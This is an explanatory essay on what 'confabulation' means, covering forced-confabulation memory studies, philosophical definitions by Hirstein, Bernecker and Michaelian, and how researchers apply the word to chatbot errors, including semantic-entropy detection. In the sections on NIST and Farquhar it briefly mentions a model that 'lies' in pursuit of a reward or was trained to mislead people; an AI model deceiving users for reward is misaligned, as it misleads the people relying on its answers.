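In one line of research, "confabulation" does refer to something that people knowingly make up. In a *forced confabulation* experiment, people have to invent answers about things they didn't see, and researchers later test whether they remember the inventions as real. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza. Children and college students watched nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles* and were then interviewed about it, with some questions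 about things that clearly hadn't happened. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other was told to answer only when certain. Later, participants were asked whether they had seen particular details in the film or only talked about them in the interview.

People who had to invent details were more likely to remember seeing them, and the effect was larger in children than in students. *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), by Zaragoza and colleagues, reported the same effect in adults. A week after an interview, participants had false memories of events they had "confabulated knowingly". These false memories were more common when the interviewer had told participants that their invented answer was correct than when the interviewer had just said "O.K."

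People can come to remember whole events in this way, though it seems to take longer. In a study by Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza, participants saw a camp counsellor stand up to make an announcement, lose her balance and knock food off a table. An interviewer then falsely told them that someone had played a prank on her, and made them explain who had done it and how. After a week, the study found no strong evidence that participants believed the story. After eight weeks, some remembered seeing the prank. Chrobak and Zaragoza later suggested that people are more likely to accept an invention if it helps to explain something that really happened, as the prank explained the fall.

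Not every study has found the effect. According to Riesthuis and colleagues, Otgaar and Howe found that inventing answers led to false memories in 6- to 8-year-olds, but not in 10- to 12-year-olds or adults. Riesthuis and colleagues combined 12 studies with 1,387 participants and found an average effect of 0.61, which is medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb. They measured it using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. However, the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a very large effect, none, or one in the opposite direction.

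The effect was large (1.12) when researchers compared each person's memories of details they had to invent with their memories of details they didn't. When they compared different groups of people, the average was 0.32, which could be due to chance. This lower average is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because half of the between-group comparisons were with people who had been free to say "I don't know" but made something up anyway, rather than with people who had answered honestly. Those who chose to make something up formed more false memories than people who were forced to, which pulled the average down.

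One explanation is that the answers people gave voluntarily had more of the sights and feelings of a real memory. Another is that people who can say "I don't know" mostly do unless they half believe their answer, so those who answered were closer to having a false memory from the start. The forced group, by contrast, included people who thought their own answers were nonsense.

The question itself may also be misleading. An interviewer who asks what logo was on a suspect's shirt implies that there was one, and people might later remember a logo because of that suggestion. Riesthuis and colleagues accept that this could account for some or all of the effect. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a review of research on lying and memory, gives an example with the same problem, a question about what someone stole in a film in which nobody stole anything.

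Forced confabulation is the best scientific support for using the word to mean a knowing invention. People know they are making something up when they answer, as the known-answer definition requires, but they have no right answer to withhold. A participant who names a logo is not hiding the real one, because there was no logo. Someone who clearly remembers a plain shirt does know something true that they leave out, but the instructions require them to name a logo anyway. Participants also aren't lying on the traditional definition, since they are doing what the experimenter asked and have no reason to expect the experimenter to believe them.

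By the time of the memory test, some of these people sincerely remember seeing what they invented. They then fit the unaware definition, although they didn't a week earlier. A possible real case is that of Paul Ingram, an American whose two daughters accused him of sexual abuse. Riesthuis and colleagues write that he formed false memories of the abuse and confessed after police officers and his pastor had pressed him for months to recall it. He later withdrew the confession but received a 20-year prison sentence.

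Something similar may happen in patients. Schnider reports that people who confabulate sometimes remember living through events they have only talked about. A patient who can't remember yesterday and bluffs that he was at work could therefore come to believe it, and give the same answer sincerely if a doctor asks again the following week.

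## What conditions must a definition of confabulation include?

A patient who falsely says he was at work may be bluffing or may believe it, and his words are the same either way. Anyone defining confabulation therefore has to decide which facts about the speaker matter, besides what he says.

The philosopher William Hirstein made the best-known attempt. Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), gave six conditions. A person confabulates if all six hold, and not otherwise:

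1. The person claims something.
2. They believe it.
3. The thought behind the claim is ill-grounded.
4. They do not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. They should know that it is.
6. They are confident of what they claim.

A thought is *ill-grounded* if it does not come from evidence or memory of the right kind. Hirstein (2009) explains in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, that a "claim" need not be in words. In one study he mentions, patients felt a fabric with one hand while half of their brain was temporarily disabled. They then pointed with the other hand to the sample they thought they had felt, and the researchers counted some of these responses as confabulations.

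The conditions about grounds reflect Hirstein's theory that damage to memory or perception produces a bad answer, and the brain processes that normally check answers fail to reject it. A healthy person who wonders whether they locked the door may picture themselves turning the key, then realise that the memory is from yesterday. Patients with damage only towards the back of the memory system often freely admit that they can't remember, because they can still check their answers.

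The known-answer definition conflicts most directly with the belief condition. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but answers "Sydney" doesn't believe the answer and knows they have no grounds for it. The belief condition also excludes bluffers and people who guess openly, whom the loosest reading of the unaware definition does not exclude.

The unaware definition also needs the condition about grounds, because without it ordinary mistakes would count as confabulation. If a traveller reads a misprinted timetable and tells a friend the wrong departure time, the traveller has said something false without knowing it, but nobody would call that confabulation. Hirstein makes the same objection to defining confabulation as "honest lying". If confabulating were just making a false claim without intending to deceive, it would include every honest mistake, as well as jokes,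 sarcasm and stories.

Even with all six conditions, the definition may be too broad. Bortolotti and Cox, in *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009), argue that definitions of this kind don't give sufficient conditions. For example, a man who confidently tells his neighbours that full moons cause accidents could meet all six, although most people would call him superstitious. Bortolotti, in *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis. Delusions and Confabulations*, uses the same superstition to show that a definition of delusion also covers ordinary irrational beliefs.

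The confidence condition may be too strict. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, argue that people who confabulate about their own minds typically have low confidence in what they say. Moscovitch's patients who readily dropped a story also seem to have been less than certain of it. Without this condition, the definition would include hesitant confabulators but still exclude liars, because liars don't believe what they say.

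### Should a confabulator know better?

Bortolotti and Cox's best-known objection is to Hirstein's condition that the person *should* know that their thought is ill-grounded. The objection relies on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. Bortolotti confirms in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations* that she and Cox apply this principle to knowledge.

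After a stroke paralysed her left side, a woman known as FD told the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran that she could walk. She also told him that she was clapping, though her left arm lay still. Bortolotti writes that, by Hirstein's definition, FD should know that her claim is ill-grounded, because she should be able to see that her arm isn't moving and remember what people have told her about it. But on one theory, the stroke also damaged the system that detects when a belief doesn't match what is happening. If so, FD couldn't have noticed her mistake, and it would be wrong to say that she should have.

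In *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, Murray and Finocchiaro quote a passage from Hirstein that provides a reply. He uses "should" in the sense that a car in perfect working order should move down the road, which does not imply a duty. In this sense, a car with a dead battery should start because a working car would. Similarly, FD should know about her arm because a healthy brain would detect the paralysis.

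This reply works for FD but not for healthy people. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen it for features such as softness or colour, and denied that position had influenced them. Their brains were working normally, and people with normal brains are not aware of this kind of influence. So by the car standard, it is not true that they should have known.

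*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) gives another example, from an experiment that Bortolotti and Cox discuss. Hypnotists told participants that one of their arms belonged to someone else and that they should forget hearing this. The participants then avoided using that arm. When researchers asked why, participants gave reasons such as the arm being stuck. Some said that if a doctor found the arm normal and told them it was theirs, the doctor would be wrong.

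Hirstein could answer that people don't need to know the true explanation to see that their own is ill-grounded. The shoppers couldn't detect the effect of position, but they could have compared the stockings and found that none was softer. Bortolotti accepts part of this in the blog post, where she says that people in such cases should usually be aware that they are saying something false, and that only their ignorance of the true explanation is "faultless".

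However, this doesn't cover every case. *Stranger than Fiction* describes another part of the study, in which people chose between four nightgowns that really were different. A shopper might correctly say that the one on the right was the softest but be wrong that she chose it for that reason, and feeling the fabric again wouldn't reveal her mistake.

Bernecker considers changing the "should know" condition to "should know under normal conditions", but thinks this fails because people are often unaware of their biases under normal conditions. To exclude those biases, Hirstein would have to define "normal" as "not confabulating", which would make the definition circular. It may be simpler to drop the "should know" condition, since FD would still count as confabulating and liars would still fail the belief condition.

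### Can a confabulation be true?

None of Hirstein's conditions requires the claim to be false. Suppose a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome gives the wrong day of the week four times in a row, then correctly answers "Tuesday" the fifth time. Hirstein thinks we may still want to call this a confabulation, because the patient got the right answer by luck.

Michaelian (2016) argues more generally, in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, that the same faulty process can produce a true memory or a false one, just as someone can hallucinate a cat when there happens to be one in front of them. In an example of Bernecker's, a hypochondriac seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence. He did have it, but nobody ever detected it.

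Most clinical definitions, including Talland's and Berlyne's, require a confabulation to be false. The philosopher Sarah Robins assumed the same in a 2016 classification of memory errors, which is based on whether a person has kept information from the event and whether their memory of it is accurate. Someone who remembers successfully meets both conditions. Someone who misremembers has kept information but gets the event wrong, like the people who heard "sugar" and "honey" and remembered hearing "sweet". Someone who confabulates has kept no information from the event and gets it wrong.

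Some people have accurate memories of an event although they have kept nothing from it. Robins suggests that they have *relearned* it. For example, someone might forget a holiday, read about it in a diary and then believe they remember it. Michaelian objects that a confabulation that happens to be true would also have to count as relearning, even though the confabulator made the story up rather than getting it from a source such as a diary.

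Michaelian therefore defines confabulation by whether the memory system is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce accurate memories. A person whose memory system is unreliable confabulates even when a particular memory is true. His typical case is SD, a runner who had suffered a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD said that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. SD had once injured that knee in a race. His memory system had combined parts of different events in a way that was unlikely to produce an accurate memory.

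Robins's assumption fits how doctors usually find confabulations, by noticing that something is wrong. But it also has the odd implication that a patient who answers "Tuesday" whenever anyone asks him the day is confabulating every day except Tuesday, even though nothing about him changes.

Bernecker agrees with Michaelian that confabulations can be true, but denies that they must be ill-grounded. In one of his examples, Jill learns that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Her friends later trick her with convincing evidence that it happened in 1964. Bernecker argues that Jill still remembers the right year but is no longer justified in believing it, so a genuine memory can be ill-grounded. A confabulation can also be well-grounded on some theories of justification. If a belief is justified when it fits a person's other beliefs, a patient with a consistent set of false memories may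 be justified in each of them.

Bernecker defines confabulation by its cause. When a person really remembers something, what they seem to remember depends on how they experienced or thought of it at the time, so a different experience would have led to a different memory. A confabulation lacks this link, either because there was no earlier experience or because the person would have "remembered" the same thing whatever it had been.

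Bernecker gives the example of Jane, who is severely depressed and remembers everyone she meets as unfriendly, even people who were kind to her. Jennifer really was unfriendly, so Jane's memory of her is accurate, and meeting Jennifer helped to cause it. But by Bernecker's test Jane isn't remembering, because she would have had the same memory even if she had thought at the time that Jennifer liked her.

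Bernecker's test is hard to apply to patients, because a doctor can't change a patient's past to see whether the memory changes. Michaelian's test has a similar problem, since it depends partly on what a memory system would produce in other circumstances. Bernecker's account is also deliberately limited to memory, so it doesn't explain why FD was confabulating about her arm.

If confabulations can be true, a definition of confabulation can't require that someone know the right answer and give a wrong one. That requirement would exclude a patient who confabulates that it is Tuesday and happens to be right.

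A supporter of the known-answer definition could answer this objection by agreeing with Robins that confabulations must be false. But Robins is also describing people who think they are remembering, and someone who knowingly gives a false answer does not think that. The supporter could instead say that people confabulate when they give an answer they *believe* to be wrong. This allows for answers that are true by accident, like that of Sartre's prisoner, but it makes confabulation almost the same as lying.

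### What would separate confabulation from lying?

Bortolotti writes in *Stranger than Fiction* that people do not confabulate intentionally. If they report something they know to be untrue, they are lying or being deceitful. If confabulation meant knowing the right answer and giving another, most ordinary lies would be confabulations. For example, a teenager who was at a party but tells her parents she was at the library would be confabulating, because she knows the right answer and chooses to give another.

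The known-answer definition still differs slightly from lying, since it includes jokers and a few participants in forced confabulation experiments and excludes liars who don't know the truth. None of these differences explains why doctors would need the word. Bernecker rejects a 1981 description of confabulation as "merely a polite term for plain lying", but under this definition that description would be nearly right.

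The definition also excludes the patients whom doctors introduced the term to describe. Hirstein gives the example of a man, retired for 20 years, who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. Under this definition, he is confabulating only if he knows what he really did yesterday and chooses to say something else. Hirstein notes that researchers broadly agree that such patients aren't deliberately lying, even though appearing healthy is an obvious motive to lie. Patients who try to leave hospital to go to work are good evidence for this consensus, though it could still be wrong.

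A philosopher can sometimes defend excluding a few familiar examples from a definition by arguing that people had misclassified them, but excluding amnesic patients is harder to defend because "confabulation" got its medical meaning from them. Using the word only for people who know the truth would give it a new meaning, and doctors would need another word for the retired man's story.

### Self-deception and hidden knowledge

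The known-answer definition works better for people who deceive themselves. In *Brain Fiction*, a review of Hirstein's book, Levy explains why self-deception is puzzling. People seem to need to know the truth in order to hide it from themselves, but if they know it, they aren't deceived. Hirstein suggests that the brain may keep a comforting belief away from the processes that would check it. He also suggests that the brain can hold the truth in a form other than an ordinary belief, such as a map of the body. A woman might then believe that her arm works while her brain's map of her body shows that it doesn't.

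If this is right, she has a stored answer, as the known-answer definition requires. But if she can't use the map to answer questions about her arm, she can't compare it with her belief and choose the false answer. Levy finds Hirstein's account of these mechanisms unclear, and self-deception may not require hidden knowledge. In a typical case that Hirstein describes and connects with the philosopher Alfred Mele's work, a doctor believes he is well despite symptoms he would diagnose as cancer in anyone else. The doctor has good evidence that he has cancer but hasn't accepted what it shows.

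Murray and Finocchiaro give choice a larger role, arguing that confabulation is a kind of "willful ignorance" that can benefit people, for example by helping couples to idealise each other and stay together. People can choose ignorance without knowing the truth. If a man refuses to open a letter with his test results and then tells his wife that he is healthy, he isn't hiding the result from her, because he has avoided learning it.

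In some patients, one part of the brain has the correct answer but the part that speaks doesn't. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. If such a patient closes their eyes and a researcher puts a key in their left hand, the right half of the brain can recognise the key but can't speak. The left half, which can speak, has no information about the key, and the patient confidently says that it is a pen or a lighter.

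Other patients behave as if they partly know the truth. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet some are friendly towards the supposed impostor. Some people who think their reflection is a stranger call the stranger by their own name. Bortolotti mentions both as possible signs of hidden recognition, and Levy doubts that people with Capgras delusion wholeheartedly believe what they say. If Levy is right, some of them don't meet Hirstein's belief condition, but that would not make them liars, because a person can half believe something.

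Bortolotti describes a woman who said that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, but who also said, in the same conversation, that he was a patient on her ward. She seems to have had full access to the truth. But someone trying to conceal her husband's death would hardly have mentioned the cremation, and the woman apparently didn't notice that her two statements conflicted. Psychiatrists would usually class her case as a delusion, though the line between delusion and confabulation is disputed.

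Everyday usage need not follow medical usage. Doctors use "shock" for a dangerous failure of blood circulation, but someone who calls a gas bill a shock isn't making a mistake. If enough people used "confabulate" for knowingly giving a wrong answer, it would acquire that meaning too. The word is already used loosely. Langdon writes in *Confabulation and delusion* that Hirstein sees confabulation in healthy adults who fabricate excuses. Many people who do that know the real reason, and Hirstein's own conditions would count them as confabulating only if they believed the excuse.

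Someone can say that they will use "confabulation" to mean knowing the right answer and giving another, and others will understand them. But that choice doesn't show that people who use the word in its standard sense are wrong.

The table compares the two definitions with the philosophers' accounts and the traditional definition of lying. "Chosen" means the speaker picks a false answer over one they know to be true.

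| Account | False? | Believed? | Ill-grounded? | Unaware? | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer definition | Yes | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Unaware definition | Yes | Yes on the strict reading, not on the loosest | Not mentioned | Yes, that it is false | No |
| Hirstein | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes, that it is ill-grounded | No |
| Robins (2016) | Yes | The person seems to remember it | No information kept from the event | Assumed | No |
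| Michaelian | Not necessarily | The person seems to remember it | Yes, because the memory system is unreliable | Assumed | No |
| Bernecker | Not necessarily | The person seems to remember it | Not necessarily, but it lacks the right link to the past | Yes | No |
| Lying (traditional definition) | Not necessarily | No, the speaker believes it false | Not mentioned | No | Not necessarily, since a liar may not know the truth |

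## What do people mean when they say that an AI confabulates?

Computer scientists used "confabulation" for machines well before chatbots like ChatGPT. In older work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, a confabulation is a stable pattern of activity that matches nothing the network has learned. Suppose a network has stored pictures of 50 faces and can complete any of them from a fragment. If someone disturbs its connections, it may settle on a face that was not among the 50. In the 1990s the inventor Stephen Thaler treated such patterns as a source of new ideas and used other networks to pick out the useful ones.

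In this sense, a confabulation need not be false. If a disturbed network produces a new toothbrush design that works well, the design is still a confabulation. A network that is given half of one stored face and completes it as a different stored face has made a mistake, but it hasn't confabulated. The definition includes no condition about whether the right answer is stored.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen gave the word an even wider meaning in 2005. He used it for a kind of reasoning that selects the concept most expected in a given context, whether or not the selection is correct. By that definition, most of what a language model writes would be confabulation, including its true statements, because the model builds its answers from likely next tokens.

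### From "hallucination" to "confabulation"

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people called its false statements hallucinations. In an April 2023 article for Ars Technica, the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" instead. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) quote his reasons in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. Edwards wrote that in human confabulation the brain fills a gap in memory "without intending to deceive others", and he saw a similar "creative gap-filling principle" in ChatGPT. He admitted that ChatGPT does not work like a brain and that the new word was imperfect too.

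Edwards assumed that the model lacks the right answer. He said ChatGPT confabulates when its data doesn't contain the information it needs and it fills the gap with plausible words. That explains a false answer about someone's great-grandmother, about whom nobody has ever published anything, but not a wrong answer to a question that the training text answered thousands of times. The psychologist Gregg Henriques, whom Pantsar and Fabry also quote, gave an explanation that could cover the second case. He too preferred "confabulation" because it implies no intent to deceive, but he blamed chatbots' errors on "problems with retrieval, source, and comprehension". If retrieval has failed, the model may well have the right answer stored.

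Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also prefers the term "confabulation" and stresses that people confabulate too. His favourite example is Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, who has said that the models paste together text from the web. Hinton says that they store weights, not text, and that Marcus is making up how he thinks they work. Marcus replied that a chatbot had invented a pet chicken called Henrietta for him, and that he had never met a human who made up anything so outlandish, except as a joke.

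Neither example is very good. If Marcus is wrong about neural networks, his theory is an ordinary mistake, which most definitions of confabulation try to exclude. And some people do sincerely make up things as strange as the chicken, as the runner SD did with his story about the piece of meat. In his reply, Marcus makes the better argument that the same error can have many causes. A chatbot's false story may resemble a patient's without coming from anything like a failed memory search.

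In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) explain why "confabulation" has caught on. Unlike "hallucination", the term doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences. It is also more considerate towards people with mental disorders, and it signals that the model means no harm. Psychiatrists and psychologists also apply it to the everyday memory errors of healthy people, so it doesn't imply that the model is ill.

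Sui and colleagues define confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to turn whatever information is at hand into a coherent story, even when some details are missing. To test whether false statements are more like stories than true ones, they trained a classifier to score how much a text reads like a story, from 0 to 1. False replies scored higher on average than true ones in all three collections of dialogue they tested: 0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561, and 0.655 against 0.638.

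We can learn little from these results about why chatbots give false answers. People wrote the original replies in the first collection and some of those in the second. In the third, where the difference was smallest, ChatGPT wrote the false replies because researchers had told it to. A person told to write a false answer might also add a few colourful details, but that wouldn't explain why people make mistakes.

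### Definitions that ignore what the model knows

Some definitions depend only on the text a model produces. The US standards institute NIST lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI in a 2024 profile. It uses the word for false content that a system states confidently, and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as informal names for the same thing. A model could produce such content because it had no answer, because it failed to retrieve the answer, or because its training had rewarded it for misleading people. NIST's definition covers all three cases, which makes sense for an organisation whose main concern is that users may be misled.

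Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, define scientific confabulation as fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually wrong, "independent of model internals". To test whether models can spot it, they took highly rated answers from a Reddit science forum and had a language model make each one false by negating a fact or swapping a key term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". Human reviewers kept 1,001 of the results.

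The model that made these changes was given a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one. Taken literally, the known-answer definition fits this better than it fits almost any patient. But the researchers chose to have the answers changed, and the model was not lying, any more than a teacher lies by writing the wrong options for a multiple-choice test. Wang and colleagues say that they draw on the clinical meaning of "confabulation", but they keep the part about coherent and convincing falsehoods and drop the part about the speaker not knowing that they are false.

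At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues (2023), whom Sui and colleagues cite, define confabulation as a mismatch between a model's answer and what a probe of its internal activity indicates is true. This is closer to the known-answer definition because it requires the model to store some trace of the truth, but it doesn't require the model to choose the false answer.

### Clinical types applied to models

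Two papers from 2026 borrow the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) wanted false answers written by a person, because a model told to answer wrongly may leave traces of that instruction in its text. One person without expert knowledge therefore answered 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming without looking anything up. For example, this person might describe the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way of correcting how proteins fold, when it actually cuts DNA.

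Marín calls this procedure provoked confabulation and cites Berlyne and Moscovitch. But a patient in the clinic may well believe a provoked confabulation, whereas Marín's volunteer had to answer questions they didn't know the answers to, and presumably often noticed that they didn't know. The procedure is closer to forced confabulation, without the later memory test. In this report's terms, most of the 212 answers are probably guesses.

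Marín also gives a second definition, which conflicts with the first. A program called an encoder turns a text into a point in space, so that texts with similar words and topics lie close together. The plausible answers to a question form a region, and Marín defines a confabulation as an answer that falls outside it. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" lies about as close to the question as "Canberra" does, so it counts as a factual error rather than a confabulation.

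By this definition, some of the volunteer's inventions are not confabulations. Their answer about the rules of an American retirement account was wrong throughout, but it used the right financial vocabulary, so it was close to the correct answer. The volunteer made it up in the same way as the answer about CRISPR. The two answers differed in how far their wording was from the correct wording, and we can't tell from that distance what a person or a model knows.

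*The Character of Confabulation*, the other paper, measures Kopelman's two types. It counts confident, elaborate false answers as spontaneous and brief ones as provoked. The researchers tested a small reasoning model, one that can write out intermediate steps before it answers, on trivia questions. With reasoning switched on, the model attempted every question, and 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked ones. With reasoning switched off, it declined to answer 69% of the time. Its accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

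All of these answers were replies to direct questions, so by the usual clinical definition they were all provoked. The paper keeps the typical style of each type but drops the difference the types are named for. It also measures whether a model that lacks an answer abstains or makes one up, which an accuracy score leaves out. One of its measurements compares the confidence a model reports with the confidence in its token probabilities, which gives some evidence of whether the model can tell that it lacks an answer. None of the measurements shows whether the model had stored the right answer.

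### Wrong and arbitrary answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the most precise definition in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers a computer uses to pick each token. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly answers that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D.

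Farquhar and colleagues exclude several other kinds of false answer from confabulation. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training text contained it, and then give the same wrong answer every time. It may "lie" in pursuit of a reward, or make a systematic error in reasoning. They think that these errors have different causes and that calling them all hallucinations is unhelpful. Their research group at Oxford, OATML (2024), complained in a blog post about the paper that "hallucination" had come to include almost every way of being wrong.

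To find arbitrary answers, the researchers ask a model the same question several times, usually ten. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group for a question about the capital of France. Without this step, a model that gave the same answer in ten different wordings would look uncertain.

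The last step is to measure how spread out the groups are, using a quantity called *semantic entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of the answers that fall into a group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula multiplies each group's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The groups contribute about 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 1.28. The table shows some other cases.

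| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All have different meanings | 2.30 |
| Groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Two groups of 5 | 0.69 |
| All give the same right answer | 0 |
| All give the same wrong answer | 0 |

The method can't distinguish between the last two rows. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia gets the same score as one that always answers "Canberra", and the method flags neither. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), saying that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confidently and systematically wrong.

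The method can also raise false alarms. One question in the study was when a broadcaster had launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both answers were correct, but the sorting step put them in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers vary in meaning, and a person still has to check whether any are wrong.

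Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, science, general knowledge and simple maths problems, using open models from 2023. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, semantic entropy ranks the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time. A version that ignores meaning and uses only the exact wording does so about 69% of the time, and chance would be 50%. The wrong answers included stable mistakes, which the method isn't designed to catch, so it probably does better on arbitrary mistakes alone.

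The paper describes confabulations as errors "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". A later paper on the same problem, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, adds that incompatible answers show that the model has no stable underlying belief. This is reasonable, because it would be odd to say that a model believes sotorasib targets G12D if it names G12C a minute later.

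Varying answers are weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Someone who half remembers a phone number may get it right on two tries out of five, and they still have some of it in memory. The model's answers about sotorasib could come from a similarly weak memory, or from a random choice between two names that often appear together. Semantic entropy would be the same in both cases.

The definition also fits some of the best-known patients badly. The man in Berne who was sure that he was in Bordeaux would probably have said so every time he was asked. The entropy of his answers would then be zero, although he was clearly confabulating. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who names a different day each time would score high. A test based on arbitrariness therefore misses patients with firm false beliefs, for whom the evidence of sincere belief is strongest.

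Farquhar and colleagues could reply that they are naming a kind of computer error, not diagnosing patients. Their definition does follow the clinical tradition in separating confabulation from deceit, since it puts a model that lies for a reward in a different category. It also excludes a model that repeats a misconception from its training text, much like the traveller who believes a misprinted timetable. Most philosophers would call neither the model nor the traveller a confabulator.

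### Hallucination, fabrication, bullshit or guess?

Critics of the word "hallucination" point out that people who hallucinate see, hear or feel something that isn't there, and there is no evidence that chatbots see or hear anything when they answer a question. Pantsar and Fabry add that writing is something people do, whereas a hallucination is something they perceive. OpenAI conceded in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the term may encourage people to think of the model as human, but kept using it. Farquhar and colleagues are more tolerant of the word because they think it caught on by pointing to something important.

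"Fabrication" doesn't suggest perception, but it often implies intent. A scientist who fabricates data knows that the data aren't real. Sui and colleagues like "confabulation" partly because it discourages readers from thinking of the output as a fabrication. Other researchers use the two words interchangeably, so a reader can't tell from "fabrication" alone whether a writer thinks the model had the right answer.

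Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to lead people away from the truth, Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and hides this. In a 2024 paper, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is at least a "soft" bullshitter, meaning that it produces text with no concern for truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about that. They think it may also be a "hard" bullshitter, which does intend to mislead. They say this because ChatGPT's design makes readers think the text comes from a being with beliefs and intentions, and because people can usefully describe the program as if it had intentions of its own.

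Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't give it any. If the intention belongs to ChatGPT's designers, the designers are the bullshitters. Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that the designers set out to deceive users in this way. They also reject the label "soft bullshit" for ChatGPT's output, because even a soft bullshitter has some agenda and ChatGPT has none.

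Calling an answer "bullshit" doesn't specify whether the right answer is stored. A politician who doesn't care about the truth may or may not know the unemployment figure, and may quote it correctly by accident. If ChatGPT is always indifferent to truth, its correct answers are bullshit too, so the word doesn't distinguish them from its errors. It is also doubtful that ChatGPT is completely indifferent. Developers train their models to make fewer false statements, which makes the output depend partly on what is true, even though it doesn't make the models care about truth.

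Alexander's comparison with a pupil in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* comes partly from his own experience. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never on questions that needed a written answer. Answering "Thomas Edison" to every question about who invented something would have been right perhaps one time in ten, but he would have been embarrassed to be caught doing it. He argues that models guess at everything because they have no shame and their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. He is puzzled instead by why they sometimes don't make things up, and his answer is that companies train them out of it as far as they can.

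Alexander is answering people who think hallucinations prove that models are nothing like human minds. If a model is guessing, its strangest failure is something most people did at school. But "guessing" makes a stronger claim about the model than "confabulation" does, because a guesser knows that they lack the answer. Alexander says the model knows its chance of being right is very small. If the model can't tell that it lacks the answer, it is more like an amnesic patient than a pupil in an exam.

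A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, made this point about a man he had known with Wernicke's, who seemed to believe his own nonsense. The commenter wrote that if such patients are the best comparison, the model isn't simply guessing. An earlier draft of Alexander's post had offered them as a second explanation, but he removed it because he had no good sense of how training would encourage that kind of error, and he came to think of it as a red herring. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but it doesn't show that models are aware of gaps in their knowledge.

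*Worth Reading* (2026), a short post on the blog ipSpace, treats shameless guesses and bullshit as the same thing. They differ in that Alexander's pupil would much rather be right, because right answers earn marks, while Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether he is right. Either could sound confident, and neither needs to know the right answer.

### Does any word for a mental state fit?

Pantsar and Fabry think that searching for a better word of this kind is a mistake. They base their argument on a theory by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor helps people understand one thing by relating it to another that they understand better. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody has found a sensible way to match up their parts, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear. "Snakes are just big worms"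 fails for the first reason, since snakes, unlike worms, can kill people.

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" is a poor term for what chatbots do because researchers don't agree on what human confabulation is. A writer could avoid this problem by specifying false memories only, but they argue that the comparison with humans would still fail. A person who confabulates in this sense seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do so.

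Researchers disagree mostly about borderline cases of confabulation. Nearly all of them would agree that the retired man who describes yesterday's work at the office is confabulating, and that a teenager lying about a party is not. That is enough agreement for a comparison with AI to be informative, just as people understand what it means for a computer to have more memory even though "memory" has no agreed definition.

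The argument about personal memories defines confabulation too narrowly. Clinicians also count false answers about public affairs as confabulation, and some blind patients confabulate about what is in front of them. A chatbot's false answer about the World Cup is more like these cases than like a false memory of a wedding.

Clinicians also disagree about whether confabulation serves a purpose. Schnider thinks a patient can confabulate because a filter in the brain has failed. If so, a chatbot's lack of purpose doesn't mean it can't confabulate.

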